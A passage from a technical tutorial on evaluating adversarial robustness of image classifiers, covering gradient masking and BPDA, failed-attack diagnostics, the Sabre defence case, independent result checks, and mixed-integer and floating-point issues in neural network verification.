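| VGG-16, clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Logit margin | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

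A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so the true robust accuracy in the last column is 0%. The search with cross-entropy left accuracy above 0% for all three networks. The second ResNet-20 is the most worrying case, because it is already weak at small budgets. Cross-entropy left 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The logit margin left 0% at both budgets.

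For a linear support vector machine, which had no zero gradients on these bubbles, the two losses gave identical results. This supports Mahmood and colleagues' explanation that the failures come from rounding. They also point out that a random start doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

### Steps with no useful derivative

Many defences mask the gradient by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers.

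The simplest kind of masking comes from an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced grey levels. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.40, and still does if the attacker brightens it to 0.43. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though a larger change would move the pixel to the next level.

Athalye and colleagues call their remedy backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The forward pass runs the real operation, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the identity function, with a derivative of 1, is close enough. In PyTorch this takes two lines:

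```
q = torch.round(x * 15) / 15
x = x + (q - x).detach()
```

After the second line, `x` holds the rounded value, but `detach()` excludes the rounding from backpropagation. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well is a mistake, because the attacker then computes gradients for a different network from the one under attack. In their tests, doing so made the attack much less effective or useless. When they used the identity function in the backward pass only, they broke rounding and JPEG-compression defences for photographs.

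Another of the nine defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the defended network kept 50% accuracy against the attack the defence's designers had built for it, but 0% against BPDA. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy above 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

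### Random networks

Some defences change the image or the network at random on every pass, so each gradient applies only to the version used on that pass. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions before each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

If a pixel's derivative averages 0.02 and single passes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05, one pass gives the wrong sign 34% of the time. Averaging ten passes reduces the standard deviation to 0.016 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 10%. If dropout was left on by accident, switching the network to evaluation mode makes averaging unnecessary.

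Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off hidden units at random. Its designers tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

Randomness also complicates counting successful attacks. If a random network misreads an altered image on 90% of passes, an attacker who tries once will probably succeed, but the image will fool the network on ten passes in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Athalye and colleagues also tried the stricter rule, and accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. A report has to state which rule the test used.

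### Gradients that vanish or explode

Other defences run a long computation, often an optimisation loop, before classifying the image. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies many factors together. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give about 600 million. Rounding errors can then be larger than the useful part of the gradient.

BPDA can skip such a loop by treating it as the identity, or the attacker can search over a different variable. Defense-GAN, which its designers tested on MNIST, uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues searched over the lists directly and found generated digits that were close to a real image and that the network misclassified. A perfect version of the defence would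 pass such a digit on unchanged, so it would give no protection.

The actual defence finds the closest picture only approximately, which interfered with the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%, and part of that figure may come from the difficulty of attacking an approximate search.

If none of these remedies gives a usable gradient, the attacker can use Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. It did better than the gradient attacks on the MNIST challenge network.

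### Indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic tests for the common failures. They run the zero-gradient, noise and unlimited-budget tests on ten images and the others on every attacked image.

| What goes wrong | Sign that the program looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is all zeros, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or attack the logits |
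| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random versions or nearby points |
| Discarded success | The network reads the last image correctly but misread an earlier one | Return the best image |
| Too few or too short steps | The best loss so far still improved by at least 1% of its whole range in the last ten steps | More steps or longer ones |
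| Attack on a stand-in | The image fools the network used for the attack but not the defended one | Include the whole defence |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

For the fourth test, suppose a targeted attack lowers its loss from 10 to 2, and the last ten steps lower it from 2.4 to 2. Those steps contributed 0.4 of the total drop of 8, or 5%, so the attack needed more steps.

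The tests would have exposed several flawed results. Researchers had tested an ensemble of networks with ten steps of PGD and measured 48% accuracy, but 100 steps reduced it to 0%. Another defence kept only the largest values in each layer, which made its loss very jagged. Averaging the gradient over 2,000 random points, taking more steps and returning the best image reduced its accuracy from 67% to 9%. The accuracy of a network that could reject suspicious images fell from 75% to 3%, and nobody had reported a problem with it before. These results are for colour photographs, with 100 images per defence.

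The tests are less informative about networks that withstand strong attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust networks, and the unlimited-budget test raised a warning for all six. They conclude that the reported accuracies are unreliable. But a single failure among ten images is enough to trigger the warning, and a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a small budget. The warning is a good reason to try another loss, but only a successful attack would show that the reported accuracy is too high. Pintor and colleagues also acknowledge that a lack of warnings from all six tests doesn't prove that the reported accuracy is correct.

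### Libraries that discard a success

The third test, for discarded successes, led Pintor and colleagues to discover that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. The libraries were CleverHans 4.0.0, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

At least one of these libraries, Torchattacks, had not changed by July 2026. The PGD code in its documentation still returned the last image without checking the others, although its APGD code keeps the best successful image.

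The fault matters most when the loss is jagged. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, it affected 23% of images for the defence that keeps only the largest values and 33% for one that transforms images at random. It didn't appear for an ordinary network. On a smooth loss, PGD usually keeps moving past the decision boundary, so an image that fools the network at step 12 normally still does at step 40.

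The short PGD loop in the previous section also keeps only its last image. To repair it, create two variables before the loop:

```
best = x.clone()
found = torch.zeros_like(y, dtype=torch.bool)
```

Then add these lines at the end of each step, after the last `clamp`:

```
    with torch.no_grad():
        wrong = model(x_adv).argmax(1) != y
    new = wrong & ~found
    best[new] = x_adv[new].detach()
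    found |= wrong
```

The accuracy under attack is the share of images with `found` equal to false. Comparing it with the accuracy on the final `x_adv` shows how many successes the old code discarded.

People who use a library can get the same protection without changing the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench wraps the network, checks every image that the attack passes through it and keeps the best one. It can run ART's PGD, for example. SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* shows how to record the loss of each image at every step, so that users can see when the attack found an adversarial image and then lost it.

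### Attacking the defence as a whole

Hummel and colleagues tried a simple defence on their MNIST network, reducing each image to 16 grey levels before classifying it. At ε = 0.15, accuracy under PGD rose from 32.47% to 46.56%, a gain of 1,409 correct classifications out of 10,000 images. Over five random starts, the gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 percentage points.

The gain is repeatable, but it is weak evidence of robustness. Hummel and colleagues made the altered images with the undefended network and rounded them afterwards, so PGD attacked a different classifier from the one they tested. They present the defence only as an illustration and warn that stronger attacks may defeat it.

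Most of the gain may come from rounding, which can shrink the perturbation. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced and each pixel is rounded to the nearest, the levels are 1/15 = 0.067 apart. When PGD brightens a black pixel by 0.15, or 2.25 levels, rounding reduces the change to 2 levels, or 0.133. Interpolating between Hummel and colleagues' results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives an accuracy of about 47% for the undefended network at ε = 0.133, almost the same as the defended network's 46.56%.

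If this explanation is right, the choice of budget made the defence look stronger than it is. At ε = 0.17, the black pixel would be 2.55 levels above black and would round to 3 levels, or 0.20. The defence would then enlarge the perturbation, and PGD at ε = 0.20 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 6.02%.

A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is bound only by the stated limits. Here the two BPDA lines would go inside the model, before normalisation, and PGD would run on the result. PGD could then use the rounding to enlarge some changes. For instance, a grey pixel rounds to level 7 at 0.49 and to level 10 at 0.64, so a change of 0.15 becomes 0.20.

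Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts gradients. The attack failed on 74% of images when it ignored the compression, but on only 1% when it included an approximation of both parts.

### The Sabre case

Sabre shows how several of these faults can get past expert reviewers. It is a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted it for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found warning signs in the published results:

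- Accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image the same grey.
- On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.
- A hundred steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM.
- On MNIST at ε = 0.3, ordinary adversarial training appeared to leave about 30% accuracy, where other researchers get around 90%. This made Sabre's improvement look much larger.

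Carlini also gave the language model GPT-4 a published checklist and images of the paper, and asked it what looked suspicious. It identified the first two problems, and Carlini confirmed that it was right. But he had supplied the checklist and pointed it to particular passages, so this was far from an independent review.

The test code caused the gradient masking by wrapping Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique meant to remedy such masking. The filter already had a useful derivative, which the wrapper replaced with 1. After Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, the original test gave an accuracy below 5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Raising the number of PGD steps from 7 to 100 brought the accuracy to 0%.

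Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked and changed the defence. Over the following weeks they released three more versions, and Carlini broke each one:

| Version | Why PGD failed | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA hid a useful derivative | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST |
| Second, with rounding | The rounding step's derivative had the wrong sign | Add BPDA around the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST with two grey levels, 100% with eleven |
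| Third, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while attacking | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, June 2024 | Steps along the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second version needed a rounding function with a derivative. Its designers wrote one that, apart from scaling, computes the rounded value minus a small multiple of x. The function's slope is therefore slightly negative between jumps, so PGD moved away from adversarial inputs.

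Only this version kept much of its accuracy on MNIST, because it rounds pixels to pure black or white. At ε = 0.3, a pixel can cross the threshold of 0.5 only if its original brightness is between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST has few such pixels. Researchers had known this since 2017, when an attack on rounding alone succeeded on 13% of images. Sabre with rounding did worse, with the attack succeeding on 21%.

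Carlini doesn't explain why the gradient pointed backwards in the fourth version, and Diallo and Patras did not confirm that his adversarial images worked. That version's MNIST network could no longer be tested usefully because its accuracy on clean images was 10%.

Carlini printed their reply to his criticisms of the paper. They objected to using a language model to judge research. They argued that the filter removes more noise from noisier inputs, which would explain why accuracy rose under attack. They attributed the comparison network's low accuracy to training it with 7 steps of PGD instead of the usual 40. They agreed with the theory about the result at ε = 0.5 but said that no attack is guaranteed to find the perturbations. That is true, but by saying so they conceded that the 92.66% figure measured the attack's failure rather than the network's robustness.

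They also said that repeated steps can do worse than one step because standard attacks keep changing an image after it has fooled the network. This is the same mistake of discarding a successful image, and keeping the best image found so far fixes it.

The main disagreement was over adaptive attacks. Diallo and Patras took the term to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and they left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside the scope of their white-box tests. Carlini replied that a white-box attacker doesn't have to use gradients, and so can use every black-box method.

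## Testing whether the attack's result can be believed

A program that attacks a network usually also reports its own success rate, so one fault can corrupt both the images and the rate. Saving the altered images and measuring them with separate code prevents this, but it can only confirm the successes. How much a failed attack shows about the network's robustness depends on how thorough the search was, and testing that takes more work.

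### Checking the images independently

The MNIST challenge run by Madry and colleagues separated the two jobs. Entrants emailed a file of altered images with 10,000 rows and 784 columns, one row per test image. The organisers' own script then confirmed that the images obeyed the rules, ran the network on them and stored its predictions. A similar check for an L∞ attack takes a few lines:

```
orig = load_test_images()          # fresh from the dataset, 0 to 1
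adv = np.load("attacked.npy")
size = np.abs(adv.astype("float64") - orig).max(axis=1)
ok = (size <= eps + 1e-6) & (adv.min(axis=1) >= 0) & (adv.max(axis=1) <= 1)
wrong = predict(adv) != labels
print(size.max(), adv.min(), adv.max(), ok.mean(), (ok & wrong).mean())
```

The originals have to come from the dataset again, because the attack may have overwritten its own copy. The small tolerance allows for rounding, since 0.3 has no exact binary form. Several faults leave a recognisable trace:

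| Reading | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Largest change close to 1 | The altered images are in a different order from the originals |
| Largest change 0 | The program saved the unaltered images |
| Largest change 0.092 instead of 0.3 | The budget is in normalised units |
| Smallest pixel −0.1 | Clipping is missing |
| NaN ("not a number") | The L2 step divided a zero gradient by its zero length |

NaN values are especially misleading because they can make a failed attack look successful. Any comparison between NaN and ε is false, so a check that rejects images whose change exceeds ε lets images containing NaN through. The network's ten logits are then NaN too, and NumPy and PyTorch both take the first as the highest, so the prediction is digit 0. The code counts an error on every image except the 980 zeros, a success rate of 90.2%. The check above accepts an image only if the comparisons are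 true, so it rejects NaN.

The prediction step should run in a new process that loads the weights from their file and measures clean accuracy first. If the attack changed the weights by mistake, the reloaded network will classify most of the altered images correctly. Anyone who plans to publish the images as 8-bit files should run the check on the images reloaded from those files.

The range check matters even for teaching material. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with MNIST code, limits the perturbation to 0.1 but never clips the altered image, so a black pixel can end at −0.1. Its ordinary network misclassifies 70.8% of the test images under 20 steps of PGD, while Hummel and colleagues' network misclassified 24.9% under the same limit. The lack of clipping may not explain the whole gap, because the networks differ, but clipping removed 44% of the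 shift in the earlier linear example.

### Counting successes

Two figures describe the result, and they have different denominators:

robust accuracy = images read correctly both before and after the attack / all test images

attack success rate = correctly read images that the attack turned into errors / correctly read images attacked

If the attack covers every correctly read image, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). Many programs instead divide all the errors after the attack by all the images, which credits the attack with errors the network made on its own. Hummel and colleagues' network misread 137 images before any attack. Assuming that it still misread them afterwards, their PGD results give:

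| ε | Images misread after the attack | Errors / all images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137 | 1.37% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 242 | 2.42% | 1.06% |
| 0.05 | 610 | 6.10% | 4.80% |
| 0.15 | 6,753 | 67.53% | 67.08% |

Using the wrong denominator more than doubles the success rate at ε = 0.02 but hardly changes it at 0.15. The inflation is worst for small budgets and inaccurate networks.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that papers differ on whether an attack counts as a success only if the network classified the original image correctly. Some papers count any change of answer, so a report has to state which rule it uses.

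The success rate of a targeted attack should also exclude images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "1", including the test set's 1,135 images of ones adds up to 11.35 percentage points to the success rate, even though the attack doesn't have to change how they are classified. Images on which the attack crashed or broke the rules should stay in the denominator as failures.

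Carlini and colleagues recommend combining different attacks in the same way as restarts, by taking the worst result for each image. A small sample can also make robust accuracy look too high. An attack that can fool the network on 3% of the test set would still fail on all 100 images in a random sample with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, giving a measured robust accuracy of 100%.

### Sanity tests with a known answer

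Carlini and colleagues' guide includes tests whose outcome is predictable in advance. A different outcome usually means that the attack is faulty.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | Far fewer errors than the attack | The gradient is masked or computed at the wrong image |
| PGD compared with FGSM | PGD causes at least as many errors | Steps too short, or a faulty projection |
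| Twice as many steps | No further fall in accuracy | The attack stopped too early |
| A larger budget | Accuracy never rises | The search gets lost in the larger region |
| No limit on the perturbation | 0% accuracy | The attack can't find errors that certainly exist |
| A gradient-free attack | Fewer successes than the gradient attack | Gradient masking |

Under an L∞ limit, the noise test moves each pixel up or down by ε at random, then clips the image. If this noise causes about as many errors as the attack, the gradient is adding little. In the earlier linear example, the gradient step shifted the score 28 times as far as such noise.

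A more demanding version of the test uses random noise as the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. If one in 100,000 permitted images is adversarial, 300,000 samples will include at least one adversarial image with probability 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95. The share is often far smaller in 784 dimensions, so finding none is little evidence about the network. If random sampling succeeds on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack can be improved.

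The tutorial chapter illustrates the test of doubling the steps. Its adversarially trained network misclassified 2.58% of the images under FGSM, 2.83% under PGD with 20 steps and 2.86% with 40. Doubling the steps added only three errors, so the attack had levelled off. The chapter describes the next run as a finer search with a smaller step size, but the code sets the step to 0.05, five times the earlier 0.01. The result of 2.84% looks reassuring, but it came from a coarser search. Printing the settings beside each result makes such mistakes easier to notice.

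The budget test works best on raw results. If a program carries earlier successes forward to larger budgets, accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. This improves the final figure but hides any rise that would have been a warning sign, so it is better to check the uncorrected curve first.

For the unlimited test on MNIST, ε = 1 lets every pixel take any valid value. The attacker could replace a 7 with a picture of a 1, so accuracy has to reach 0%. The step size has to grow with the budget. Minimum-norm attacks have a similar limit. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a median adversarial distance above 9 can't be right.

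Another recommended check is to attack an undefended version of the same network. If an attack can't break a network known to be weak, its failure against a stronger one isn't evidence that the stronger one is robust. For instance, running FGSM on Inkawhich's weights should reproduce the tutorial's accuracy at every budget.

Carlini and colleagues warn that these tests are neither necessary nor sufficient. Training gave the MNIST challenge network real robustness, yet it fails the last test because a gradient-free attack beat the gradient attacks on it. A surprising result needs an explanation, but it doesn't by itself refute the defence.

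### Why accuracy can fall below 10%

Carlini and colleagues' guide says that an unlimited attack should bring accuracy to 0%. People often expect accuracy to stop at 10%, the level of random guessing, and the guide could encourage this because it also says that accuracy at high distortion should reach the level of guessing. The two statements are compatible, because 10% is the most accuracy a network can keep at high distortion and 0% is the least.

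At ε = 0.5, an attacker who knows nothing about the network can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. If the network classifies that image as an 8, it is right on the 974 eights in the test set and wrong on everything else, an accuracy of 9.74%.

An attacker with gradients can also attack the images of eights. Each eight has its own region of permitted images, and the attack succeeds if the network misreads any image in that region. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time because they are independent of the label, but an untargeted attack can push accuracy below that because it searches for images the network misreads. At ε = 0.30, Hummel and colleagues' PGD attack left the network reading only 41 of 10,000 images correctly.

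If an accuracy curve flattens near 10%, the labels of the images the network still classifies correctly can show why. If nearly all these images show the same digit, the attack is probably pushing every image towards that digit, as a targeted attack does. If they are spread over all ten digits, the search is more likely getting stuck.

### Planting an adversarial input for the attack to find

The unlimited test checks the attack far outside the budget of interest. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test within the budget. Their binarization test alters the network so that an adversarial input certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds one. For each test image, it works as follows:

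1. Keep every layer except the last. In Inkawhich's network, these layers turn an image into 128 numbers.
2. Sample random images well inside the permitted region, and others exactly at distance ε from the original.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs, one for the original and the inner images and one for the images at distance ε. It has to separate the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

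Every sampled image at distance ε is now an adversarial input within the budget. The score is the share of test images for which the attack finds such an input, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover a range similar to that of the original logits, because otherwise the test could miss failures caused by very large logits.

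The test can be too easy, so they also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack has. If random search scores nearly as high as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. Adding inner images makes the test harder, and adding images at distance ε makes it easier. They advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds.

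Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. All thirteen evaluations were too weak, and eleven of them failed the test. In one case, the attack scored only 0.04 because the code had left batch normalisation in training mode. After they corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

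Two faulty evaluations passed the test. One attacked the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the prediction was wrong, the attack sometimes changed it to the correct label, and the code counted those images as robust. The test can't detect this mistake because its two-output network classifies every original image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels always match. The test was too easy for the other evaluation, since random search already succeeded on more than 75% of images.

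Failing the test is also limited evidence against an attack. Four improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they had greatly reduced the measured robustness of the defences. A low score shows that the attack misses some adversarial inputs, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured one, but the adversarial inputs it did find are still valid.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

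When every attack on an image fails, exact verification can determine whether an adversarial input exists within the allowed perturbation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Convolutions and fully connected layers are already linear. A ReLU is not, because its output r equals its input v when v is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that v must lie between a lower bound l below 0 and an upper bound u above 0. One extra variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, then describes the ReLU exactly:

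r ≥ 0

r ≥ v

r ≤ u·a

r ≤ v − l(1 − a)

With l = −2 and u = 3, the two possible values of a give:

| Constraint | a = 0 (unit off) | a = 1 (unit on) |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | r ≥ 0 | r ≥ 0 |
| r ≥ v | r ≥ v | r ≥ v |
| r ≤ 3a | r ≤ 0 | r ≤ 3 |
| r ≤ v + 2(1 − a) | r ≤ v + 2 | r ≤ v |
| Together | r = 0, with v from −2 to 0 | r = v, with v from 0 to 3 |

The program finds the nearest image that the network classifies as a 9 by minimising ε subject to these constraints, the limits −ε ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel, and the requirement that the logit for "9" is at least as high as every other logit.

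The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but allows outputs the network can't produce. In the example, an input of 0.5 could then produce any output from 0.5 to 1.5, although the true output is 0.5. The answer to this relaxed problem is therefore a lower bound on the true distance. The solver then chooses a unit, splits the problem into one part with a = 0 and one with a = 1 for that unit, and repeats the process on each part. It discards a part as soon as that part's lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial image already found. When no parts remain, the nearest adversarial image found is provably the nearest that exists.

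In the worst case the number of parts doubles with every ReLU, so good bounds are essential. Suppose a first-layer unit has an input of 1.2 on the original image and absolute weights that add up to 8. At ε = 0.1 its input stays between 0.4 and 2.0, so the unit is always on and needs no extra variable. At ε = 0.2 the range is −0.4 to 2.8, so the solver has to consider both the on and off cases.

Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. In the first, an average of 121 ReLUs per image could switch between active and inactive, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the second, 546 could switch, and verification took 136 seconds. The difference came from the training method, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

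### A worked example: from a 7 to a 9

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier is a public library, MIPVerify. Its introductory notebook uses the small network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units mentioned earlier. The first test image is a 7, and the notebook searches up to an L∞ distance of 0.05 for the nearest image that the network scores as a 9.

The bounds settled 34 of the 60 hidden units, leaving 26 variables restricted to 0 or 1 and therefore 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. Before any splitting, the solver's lower bound on the distance was about 0.0057, and the best image found was at 0.0463. After the solver had examined 70 parts in 2.5 seconds, the two figures met at 0.0460847. The whole run took 55 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds for the hidden units.

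The notebook then runs the network on the original and the altered image:

| Digit | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.833970937815984 | 4.288351484573889 |
| 9 | 0.40145201599055125 | 4.288351484573882 |

The notebook's text says that the altered image gives "9" the highest score, but "7" is still ahead by 0.000000000000007. The image is almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers, but the network still classifies it as a 7, so it isn't yet a success by the rules above.

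The problem requires the score for "9" to be at least equal to the others, so the nearest image that satisfies it has an exact tie, and rounding determines which digit comes out ahead. Requiring "9" to lead by 0.001 would prevent the tie and barely increase the distance. The gap between the two logits closed by 4.43 over a distance of 0.0461, an average of 96 per unit. At that rate, a lead of 0.001 would add only about 0.00001 to the distance.

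This result can be used to test attack code. No image within 0.046 of this 7 is classified as "9", so an attack that reports one contains a measurement error. A targeted attack at ε = 0.05 should succeed, and if it doesn't, the search is weak. The distance applies only to "9". Another wrong digit might be closer, so finding the nearest error requires checking the other eight targets as well.

### How close gradient attacks came to the exact answer

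Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini and Wagner attack with exact minimum distances on a tiny MNIST network of 24 units per hidden layer. They used ten images and targeted all nine wrong digits for each. Their verifier, Reluplex, finished 38 of the 90 L∞ cases for the ordinary network. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the exact minimum averaged 0.038, with the minimum 11.6% shorter on average. For the adversarially trained network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the average gap was again 11.6%.

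In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack found, which the averages don't show. The gradient had led the attack towards a nearby adversarial input and away from the nearest one. Starting with a small step towards the nearest input fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance, and random first steps helped little. The unfinished cases also call for caution, because the attack may do worse on images that are hard to verify.

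Tjeng and colleagues measured the gap at fixed budgets over the whole test set. The first four networks in the table share an architecture and were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss. The fifth is a fully connected network trained on PGD images. The last column uses only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
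|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| 0.1 (PGD training) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

In the first row, PGD missed about one in nine of the images that were vulnerable and initially classified correctly. The two error rates differ by only 0.27 points because just 2.49% of the images were in that group. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed more than two in five such images.

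PGD failed mostly on images whose nearest adversarial input lay close to the edge of the budget, where fewer starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have many such images, and it would then look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't. These results predate APGD and AutoAttack, which would probably miss fewer adversarial inputs.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

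Carlini, Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that exact methods could handle only a few hundred units. An annual competition now tracks progress. Eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues list thirteen tools for 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

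The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear upper and lower bounds for each layer on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to prove the result, it splits uncertain ReLUs into their two cases and tries again. It still uses mixed-integer programs for some smaller networks.

The 2026 problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the problems for that classifier let the attacker change only one pixel, so its size makes the progress look greater than it is. The competition's vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, have only two or three layers, about 60% clean accuracy and a budget of 1/255. A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved it.

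A verifier can handle small digit networks if their training keeps most ReLUs fixed. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors for all 10,000 test images with two of their networks. Inkawhich's network is harder to verify because it has 58,624 ReLUs and its ordinary training didn't keep them fixed, so at ε = 0.1 a verifier would probably run out of time on many images. Those images should be counted separately, as neither robust nor fooled, which makes robust accuracy a range instead of a single figure.

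### How rounding can undermine a proof

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The network in use rounds after every operation, so a proof about the exact version may not hold for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which can vary between processors.

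Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to contradict MIPVerify's results. They took a digit that MIPVerify had declared robust at ε = 0.1 and darkened it almost to the point where MIPVerify would no longer declare it robust. They then found the permitted image closest to being misread and randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 until the real network misread it.

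They tried 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images with each of five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, and succeeded in 16 of 160 MNIST cases and 66 of 160 CIFAR-10 cases. The starting images were darkened test images, chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial inputs inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

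Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the verifier's own arithmetic has errors of unknown size. A margin in the logits is still useful evidence for someone testing their own digit network. In Jia and Rinard's successful cases, the correct digit led by at most 0.00032 before the random changes. If a verifier shows that the correct digit always leads by at least 0.01, ordinary rounding is unlikely to change the answer.

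That reasoning fails if an attacker supplied the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour, because it doesn't occur when the network is computed in exact arithmetic.

The 2026 competition changed its rules to deal with rounding. A tool that reports an adversarial input must supply one that obeys the input limits exactly. The organisers run that input through a fixed version of the software. If the network's outputs meet the condition only within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. If their software reproduced the two logits in the MIPVerify example, that image would fall into this category.

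Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such problems. In one configuration, one of them, ESBMC, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that didn't exist.

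## Whether the altered image is still the same digit

An attack succeeds only if a person still sees the original digit in the altered image. Attack code can't check this, so it relies on the assumption that any change within the perturbation budget leaves the digit unchanged. That assumption often fails at common MNIST budgets. A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer for every image within the budget, but it can't prove that the answer is right for all of them.

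### What a budget of 0.3 permits

| Budget (L∞) | Brightest a black pixel can become | Darkest a white pixel can become | Remaining contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
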